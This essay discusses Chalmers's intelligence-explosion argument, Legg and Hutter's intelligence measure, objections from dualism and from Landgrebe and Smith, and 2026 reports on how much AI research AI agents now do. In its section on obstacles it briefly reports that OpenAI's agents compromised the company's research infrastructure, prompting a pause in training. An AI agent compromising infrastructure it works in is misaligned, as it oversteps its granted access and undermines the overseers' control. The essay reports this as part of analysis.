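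A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley suggested a parody. A superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't usually produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit what any teacher can do. A machine that designs machines has more freedom, because it can change its successor's hardware and the way its successor learns. We therefore have good reason to expect design to go further than teaching, but we don't know from this how much further.

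Chalmers thinks the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it. He also points out that speed could make up for a lack of brilliance. A machine that did in one second what hundreds of Manhattan Project scientists did in five years would far surpass us, even if it were no cleverer than them.

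### Legg and Hutter's measure

"10% more intelligent" means something only if there is a scale. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an exact one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their informal definition is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. Its intelligence is:

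Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simple environments count most, because an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

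The score depends only on what the agent does. Block would reject it as a definition of intelligence, because a big enough lookup table could copy a clever agent for long enough to score almost as well. This is no problem for Chalmers's argument, because he has agreed to count only behaviour.

A bigger problem is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and we have to choose that machine. Suppose that on one reference machine a maze takes 3 bits to describe and a card game takes 6, while on another the maze takes 6 and the card game 3 (realistic numbers would be much larger). An agent that is perfect at the maze and useless at cards gets 1/8 from these two environments on the first machine, but only 1/64 on the second. An agent with the opposite talents gets the opposite scores. So which agent ranks as more intelligent depends on the machine we choose.

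This disagreement is limited, because a program for one machine will run on another if we add a translator. The lengths of the shortest programs can therefore differ by no more than the length of the translator. But a translator of only 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that any agent a computer can run comes close to the highest possible score with a suitably chosen reference machine. Most such choices would look perverse, but the formula allows them.

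The scale also has a maximum of 1, so if humans score more than 0.01, no machine could score a hundred times as much, even if it outperformed us at everything. Chalmers anticipated this kind of difficulty, noting that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. So he restricts it to scales that roughly match our ordinary idea of being much more intelligent.

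Dennett doubted that people could devise a fair scale, because any measure we made would be too human-centred. Chalmers answered that a human-centred measure would at least capture something that matters to humans, so an explosion on that scale would still be important. This seems right, since it won't matter much that we chose the scale if machines start to cure diseases or win wars much better than we can.

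### Where a non-physical mind would matter

Chalmers admits that judging intelligence by behaviour alone doesn't answer one objection. If a non-physical mind helps to control what people do, contrary to causal closure, then a copy of the brain's physical processes won't behave like a person. If engineers also can't emulate or create such a mind, human-level AI may be impossible. He considers this the most important remaining objection, although he sees little evidence for it.

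Even this might not prevent an explosion, because a system far less intelligent than we are overall could start one if it could design a significantly better system, which could then do the same. It isn't clear that any such system is possible, and Chalmers says that humans are the clearest case of a designer able to start the process. But a soul that we need only for friendship or prayer would not prevent an explosion, so a dualist who wants to rule one out would have to show that the soul is indispensable to engineering.

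A dualist who did show that would still have to deal with another of Chalmers's routes to an intelligence explosion. People might improve their own brains with drugs, genetic changes or implants, and then use their improved brains to discover further improvements. They would presumably keep their souls. Chalmers stipulates that people whose thinking relies partly on non-biological components count as artificial, so an intelligence explosion could happen even if every designer needed a soul. He expects this route to be a first stage at best, but for biological reasons that don't involve the soul. Living tissue is slow, and the brain's structure may limit how far anyone can improve it.

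### Impossible for mathematical reasons?

People can also deny that machines will ever match us without mentioning a soul. The scientist and entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith do so in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), where they argue that AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible. In outline:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the central nervous system.
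2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets the model run on a computer.
3. So no computer will ever have human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a strong sense. A complex system draws in energy, its parts and their relations keep changing, and its behaviour depends on its history and surroundings. Its past is therefore not a representative sample of its future. The planets, by contrast, are a simple system. The same few bodies keep obeying the same equations, so astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can write down adequate equations for a complex system, and that a program which learns from past examples will fail when the system does something different.

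Landgrebe and Smith used conversation as their test case. In *There Is No General AI* (2019), subtitled *Why Turing machines cannot pass the Turing test*, they argued that no computer could master human dialogue in its full generality, although one might manage in a narrow setting. Machines have since passed the test with Jones and Bergen's judges. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that a short chat isn't dialogue in its full generality. But the judges could raise any subject they liked, so the setting was hardly narrow, and the models had learned from past examples.

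The trouble is probably that modelling a system and matching its abilities are different tasks. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in London on a particular day three months from now, because tiny errors in their measurements grow too quickly. Their models can still produce realistic weather for that day, with fronts and showers of the right size. Similarly, a machine need not predict what any actual person would say next in order to say something sensible. (Aaronson's distinction between simulating a particular brain and simulating something brain-like is much the same.)

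The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport replied to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He argues that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that success is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible or that no other kind of theory could work. He adds that a perfect model of human intelligence may be unnecessary and might not help.

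Landgrebe and Smith could rightly answer that practical impossibility is enough to stop an engineer, but it is a much weaker claim than mathematical impossibility, because techniques change. Rapaport's point about perfection is more damaging, because Chalmers requires an emulation to reproduce only approximate patterns of behaviour, and the engineers who built today's language models didn't emulate a brain at all.

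The theorist Arkady Plotnitsky raised a milder worry about complexity in response to Chalmers's paper. Chalmers replied that people would probably be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed a second century for whatever else in the brain's structure matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these estimates were not scientific. The extra time helps if the only obstacle is that brains are complicated, but not if Landgrebe and Smith are right.

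### How much AI research AI now does

Chalmers could only argue about whether machines would help to design their successors, but AI companies now publish figures on how much they do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, rates the company's own research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organization. It estimates that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February.

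The Chinese journalist Yang Chen (2026) explains that AI "leads" a piece of work when people give high-level instructions and supervise, and the AI does most of the rest. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, adds that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of it. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. (An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.)

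OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how often the company's agents finish the tasks researchers give them, grouped by how long each task would take a person. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the agents' own improvement could be larger or smaller than these increases.

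Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". But the researchers find the agents so useful that the median respondent in OpenAI's survey would rather lose 40% of their team's staff than lose the best coding agents.

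It is harder to tell how much faster AI is improving as a result. The evaluation group METR studied this question from inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. Another METR team's paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

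One dispute comes close to testing the proportionality thesis. Anthropic had estimated that, to double the overall pace of AI progress, its models would have to raise researchers' productivity about ten times as much as they already did. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post from April 2026, takes this to mean about a fortyfold speed-up, and guesses that about fivefold would be enough. On either estimate, a large increase in the speed of research labour produces a much smaller increase in progress. But both estimates concern how fast people and machines work, and the thesis is about how good their designs are.

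These figures don't show that an intelligence explosion has begun. Chalmers's argument requires each generation of machines to create a better one, and at present people and machines create the next generation together. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

### What is holding the machines back

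By the summer of 2026, Claude was writing so much of Anthropic's code that people couldn't review it fast enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. If machines did half of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would take half as long, and if machines did nine-tenths, it would take a tenth as long. The remaining time would all be human work, so faster machines wouldn't reduce it.

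In September, OpenAI predicted in an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), that the tasks hardest to automate will increasingly limit its progress. It also named computing power as a limit, which may become more important as other limits ease. A shortage of chips would hold back designers equally whether or not they had souls, and reviewers are scarce because people's time is limited.

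The agents' weakness at writing code for running models doesn't seem to come from lacking a mind either. If machines failed because they lacked real understanding, we might expect them to be worst at noticing that something has gone wrong and best at writing software to a specification. OpenAI found nearly the reverse. There are several ordinary explanations. For example, this kind of code may be harder to write because it has to fit into a very large existing system, or a failing training run may be easy to spot because it gives obvious signs.

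Some of the obstacles were decisions to restrict the work. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks for rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra models, and the computing power allocated to them fell by 59% the next week. But researchers moved other work onto the idle chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Chalmers had thought the most likely defeaters would be motivational ones like these, in which people or machines choose not to go on. He also doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States would try to stop such research, they agreed that it wouldn't, for fear that another country would get there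 first.

If agents lack a mind that research requires, the lack would most likely show in deciding what to work on. Someone like Logan might say that choosing a research problem requires caring about the answer, and that a machine can't care. OpenAI's people still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide when to release a model, but the company has good reasons to keep these decisions for itself, whatever its agents can do. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. But a plan takes fewer words than the code that carries it out, even when a person writes both, so the small share is weak evidence of how well agents would plan.

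OpenAI reported that in roughly the first half of the year, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Someone who believes that machines lack a necessary non-physical mind might see the same gap here, with people supplying the judgment that the agents lack. To support that view, they would need to find a kind of judgment that doesn't improve in agents even as engineers give them more computing power, better training and the information that people have. OpenAI hasn't reported one, and the share of these longer tasks that agents finished without help nearly tripled between March and October.
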